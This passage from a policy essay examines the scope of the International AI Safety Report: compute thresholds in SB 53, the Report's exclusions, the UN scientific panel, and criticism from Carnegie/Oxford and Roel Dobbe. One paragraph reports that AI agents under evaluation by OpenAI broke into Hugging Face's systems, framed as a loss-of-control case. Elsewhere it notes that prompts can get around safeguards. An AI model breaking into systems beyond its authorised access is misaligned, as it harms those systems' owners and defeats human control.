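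The Seoul text also leaves out the word "today's". Read literally, the Bletchley wording fixes the standard at November 2023, when GPT-4 was among the best models, and many models have passed that level since. The governments presumably meant the standard to move, and the Seoul wording fits that better. But a moving standard has the same drawback as the capability condition, because a model can stop meeting the definition when a competitor releases a better one.

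### Defining the frontier by compute

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, avoids this problem by defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks", a phrase that also appears in recitals 98 and 99 of the EU AI Act. The adaptability requirement resembles the Report's, but the design requirement again makes the definition depend partly on the developer's intention.

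The usual argument for compute is that it predicts capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites research on "scaling laws", which found that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, and smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, when they can't yet measure the model's capabilities.

Anthropic has since released evidence that the threshold in SB 53 excludes some frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms and argued that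 compute was no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic that its figure includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's statement covers "most" models, so its largest ones may well have used more than 10^26. In that case, the threshold would still catch the largest models but miss smaller ones that were also among the best in the world when they came out.

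This weakness gets worse as algorithms improve. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds, a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations takes only 10^26, and SB 53 no longer classes it as a frontier model even though it is just as capable. Later training can also make a model more capable without any improvement in the first stage. Radar Digital reports data from Kaplan showing that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were nearly equal at predicting text after their first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

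Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This is the figure in the EU's presumption. He said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. He also argued that rules should take account of what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

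A lower threshold would cover more of these models, but only until algorithms improve again. The EU is better prepared for this than California, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Report has no threshold to update, so its focus includes a Claude model trained with 10^25 operations if that model is among the most capable. This criterion suits a review of existing models, but a developer planning its next model could not use it to find out which rules will apply.

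## What the scope leaves out and what critics say

The Report's scope is not binding on companies, but governments that rely on the Report will learn little from it about the harms it leaves out. Some of these harms come from technology that the definition excludes. Others come from general-purpose AI itself, and several of those were set aside in 2026 even though the definition stayed broad.

### Narrow AI, weapons, benefits and policy

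The largest exclusion is narrow AI. The first two editions say it can do serious damage, and give biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations as examples. The report uses evidence about narrow AI in places, but does not assess its risks.

The 2025 Report keeps two of the Interim Report's reasons for covering only general-purpose AI, its rapid progress and its less-studied risks, but drops the short deadline. The limit had looked temporary but became a choice on the merits, although Bengio and his team added that the scope of any future edition was still undecided. Their reasons are good ones for deciding where a review can add the most knowledge. They don't show that general-purpose AI does more harm than other AI, since a well-understood hazard can still hurt more people than a poorly understood one.

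Both editions also leave out lethal autonomous weapons. They mention these weapons as a military use of narrow AI and add that other forums cover such topics. The point about other forums applies to all such weapons, but some could run on general-purpose AI. The Report lists PaLM-E, a model that controls robots, as general-purpose AI, so a weapon that ran on a similar model would meet the definition.

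The Report mentions the benefits of AI but does not try to assess them fully. It argues that people can enjoy the benefits safely only if someone manages the risks. This explains why risks deserve a report, but a health minister deciding whether hospitals should use a chatbot needs to know about both the risks and the benefits.

The governments at Bletchley had ruled out policy recommendations from the start. The Interim Report went further and left out policy interventions, so its chapter on reducing risks covered only technical methods. The 2025 Report still called its chapter "Technical approaches to risk management". In 2026 the title became "Risk management", and the chapter covers institutional problems and ways for society to absorb shocks from AI. The writers still don't recommend policies, but they consider a wider range of responses, even though they cover fewer risks.

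### The 2026 focus on emerging risks

The 2025 Report had separate sections on 13 risks, and the 2026 Report has eight.

| Type of risk | Sections in the 2025 Report | Sections in the 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyber offence, biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
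| Malfunctions | Reliability, bias, loss of control | Reliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market, global research divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Labour market, human autonomy |

The 2026 Report acknowledges in a footnote that its scope is narrower than the previous edition's, and gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what that edition addressed. It also drops the previous edition's sections on market concentration and the research divide (the concentration of AI development in a few rich countries and China).

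Two of these topics, the environment and the global "AI Divide", had been expanded only a year before they were cut. Bengio wrote in his note at the end of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) that the next edition should treat both in more detail. The 2025 Report gave each a section, and the following year's edition dropped both sections.

The Report did not narrow its definition of general-purpose AI to match. A hiring tool built on a language model presumably still counts, but the Report no longer has a separate section on unfair treatment of applicants. Readers therefore need to check both the kind of AI and the kind of harm to know what the Report covers.

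Bengio and colleagues' main argument for focusing on emerging risks, those at the frontier of AI capabilities, is that a careful review should be most useful where scientists know least. If policymakers act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. This dilemma is worst when evidence is scarce. Bengio and colleagues also cite the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity as frontier risks while recognising wider concerns such as fairness and privacy. They leave those wider concerns to other assessments, including the one by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

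The list of risks fits this argument only roughly. The writers say that the evidence on harms from AI-generated media is now robust, and people can make convincing fake images with models far from the frontier, yet the topic kept its section. The energy needed to train the largest models is more clearly a frontier problem, but the environment no longer has a section. The division of labour with other bodies probably explains the new list better than the definition of emerging risks does.

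Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 edition that AI safety in India and the Global South is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. This is slightly at odds with the cuts, since the section on the research divide had been the natural place to discuss these issues.

### What the UN panel has covered

The UN General Assembly established the panel in August 2025. According to UN News (2026), its 40 experts come from every region, serve in a personal capacity, and assess the science but do not regulate. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

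The panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, five months after the 2026 Report came out. For those five months, the Report was complementing an assessment that nobody could read yet. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains:

- the science of AI and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
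- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

It considers opportunities as well as risks, so it covers the benefits that Bengio's team leaves out. The environment is again a named subject, and bias and privacy would fit under human rights. Copyright does not appear in any of the seven headings. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

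The panel has gone beyond the broad social questions. Its first thematic brief, in September 2026, was about loss of control, which also has a section in the 2026 Report. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release on the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system.

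The 2026 Report and the UN panel define "loss of control" somewhat differently. The Report uses the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and judged in February that current systems were not capable of this. The UN panel uses it when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. This is a lower bar, because people might manage to stop a system once without being able to do so reliably. A government that reads both documents could easily mistake the difference in wording for a disagreement about the facts.

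### The Carnegie and Oxford criticism

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed the idea of two complementary reports in August 2024, before the UN panel existed. The proposal followed a workshop run by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. One co-author, Kwan Yee Ng, had helped write the Interim Report, and another, Scott Singer, later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition.

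Critics praised the Interim Report but pointed out that advanced general-purpose AI is "only a small slice of AI". The scope omits facial recognition and the recommendation algorithms that choose which posts and videos people see, although both already have large effects on society. This describes the gap fairly, although a recommendation algorithm rebuilt around a language model would count as general-purpose AI, as the fine-tuned hiring tool does. The argument that the report should focus on general-purpose AI because its risks are less studied is a reasonable answer only if somebody else assesses the better-studied risks and governments read the result.

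Pouget and colleagues also objected that the Interim Report looked only at risks, when many countries care at least as much about benefits. They had in mind low-income countries, but also China and France, which want to build up their own AI industries. Such countries might think a report on advanced AI risks reflects others' priorities and ignore its findings.

In support, they quoted a dissent by Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the Expert Advisory Panel. It is the first of the Interim Report's two notes under "Differing views", both by Seoighe, and in it he called the general tone "excessively negative". He worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that the report would therefore have less influence on policymakers. His complaint is more about language than scope, since a report could cover only risks and still make clear that people can reduce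 them.

In his second note, on scope, Seoighe asked for future editions to cover more harms, including the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and to assess the regulations that might limit them. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. The 2025 Report partly addressed this by describing such assessments as "highly relevant for AI systems of all kinds", but the 2026 Report's focus leaves human rights largely to other bodies.

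Pouget and colleagues recommended filling the gap with a second report instead of widening the one by Bengio's team. Independent scientists would keep writing a narrow report on advanced AI at least once a year, and the UN would produce a broader one on risks and benefits over a cycle of several years. Pouget and colleagues thought that widening the existing report would slow the work down and give governments more to disagree about, and that countries such as the UK and the US might worry that it diluted the discussion of risk.

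The 2026 arrangement matches this proposal well in subject matter but less well in method. Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN report to be slow and political, with governments helping to write it, as they do at the IPCC. They thought governments would be more likely to act on findings they had negotiated themselves. They warned that a purely scientific UN process might weaken the content on risks without winning governments' support. The panel, made up of independent experts, looks more like the model they advised against. It also publishes every year and issues quick briefs on frontier AI, so it competes with the narrow report on speed.

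The narrow report also lacks the permanent international home they wanted, since the UK's AI Security Institute still provides most of its secretariat. They suggested that the two bodies share advisers and experts, and having Bengio head both goes well beyond that. This should help prevent duplication, but it also gives governments less of a second opinion than they would expect from two separate institutions.

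### Dobbe's objection to "system"

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology published a response, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a week after the 2025 Report came out. He works in *system safety*, an engineering discipline that developed around software in aircraft and other dangerous machinery. His earlier paper, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), argued that safety depends on technology, people and institutions together. The response applies that argument to the Report's vocabulary.

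Dobbe objects that the 2025 glossary defines a "system" as only models and other technical components, which leaves out the users and the organisation around them, including its rules and work instructions. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to draft discharge letters, and a tired doctor signs one with the wrong dose. The model made the error, but the hospital could have prevented the harm with a second check or a lighter workload. An investigator who looks only at the technical components may never consider those remedies.

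He also thinks the Report confuses safety with reliability. A facial recognition program can work perfectly and still do serious harm if its owner uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aircraft are often wrong, but flying is safe because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

The glossary would be easy to amend, and the list of general-purpose models would stay the same, because the definition of a model doesn't depend on the definition of a system. But under the 2025 rule, a system is general-purpose if its model is, so the wider meaning of "system" would make the whole hospital ward a general-purpose AI system, even though a ward has a fairly specific purpose. It would be simpler to keep "system" for the product and use another term for the product together with its surroundings. Dobbe calls this larger whole "sociotechnical".

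Elsewhere, the 2025 Report also says much of what Dobbe wants it to say. Its chapter on risk management recommends a system safety approach that includes "organisational structures, and human factors". It criticises current tests for focusing on the model and neglecting who uses it and for what. Dobbe welcomed the passage on system safety but noted that it is missing from the executive summary, the part ministers are most likely to read.

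Dobbe informally reviewed the 2026 edition, and Shalaleh Rismani, who had written a paper with him on hazard analysis for AI, was a core writer. Their involvement may have contributed to the broader chapter on risk management, although the Report doesn't say so.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has since included system safety assessment among its priorities and noted that such audits are still uncommon. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, has also called for assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it".

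Salvaggio (2026) makes a related complaint about the UN panel's definition of AI in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. Salvaggio argues that the wording leaves out the people who develop and train the models, which makes it harder to hold them accountable. Dobbe is more concerned with the people who use AI and the places where they use it, but both think a purely technical definition hides human decisions.

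### Is breadth itself a hazard?

Dobbe's other objection is to the technology itself, however the Report defines it. He borrows the idea of a "curse of flexibility" from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but software has no such physical limit, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody fully understands what the program should and should never do. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case. Engineers normally derive safety requirements from the setting in which people will use a product, but a model meant for every setting has no particular setting from which to derive them. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that simpler, purpose-built models would often be better where lives are at stake.

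Bengio and his team agree with much of this. The 2025 Report lists breadth of use among the technical obstacles to managing risk, because nobody can test a system in every situation where people might use it. Language alone makes this impractical, since people speak thousands of languages. The Report also says that companies could get around regulations by switching a system from one application to another. It concludes that safety is hard to assure, whereas Dobbe concludes that people should often avoid the technology. The Report is not allowed to give that kind of policy advice.

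"Oxymoron" is probably too strong, even by Dobbe's own principles. If safety belongs to the whole system, a narrow model isn't safe on its own either. And if an unreliable weather forecast can be part of safe aviation, a general-purpose model could be part of a safe service, provided the people who run it restrict its use and plan for its mistakes. The curse of flexibility makes this harder with a general model, so engineers have good reason to prefer a simple model when it is adequate for the task.

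This objection also partly supports the Report's choice of subject, because if breadth makes AI harder to control, it makes sense to assess broad AI separately. But the Report classifies a product by its underlying model, so an enquiry service that answers only questions about train times gets the same label as an unrestricted chatbot. For Dobbe, limiting the service to train times is what makes it possible to discuss whether it is safe.

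A different worry is that the category is too broad or vague to be useful. Uuk and colleagues raised it about the EU's draft wording, and Bengio himself conceded in 2024 that any subgroup of AI is hard to define cleanly. Vagueness does less harm in a scientific review than in a law, but it can still mislead readers. The category includes chatbots, image generators, robots and protein models, but the 2025 Report notes that many safety tests focus on text and may be less relevant to other kinds of data. When the Report says that users can use prompts to get around the safeguards of "general-purpose AI", the evidence is mostly about chatbots and has very little bearing on AlphaFold 3.
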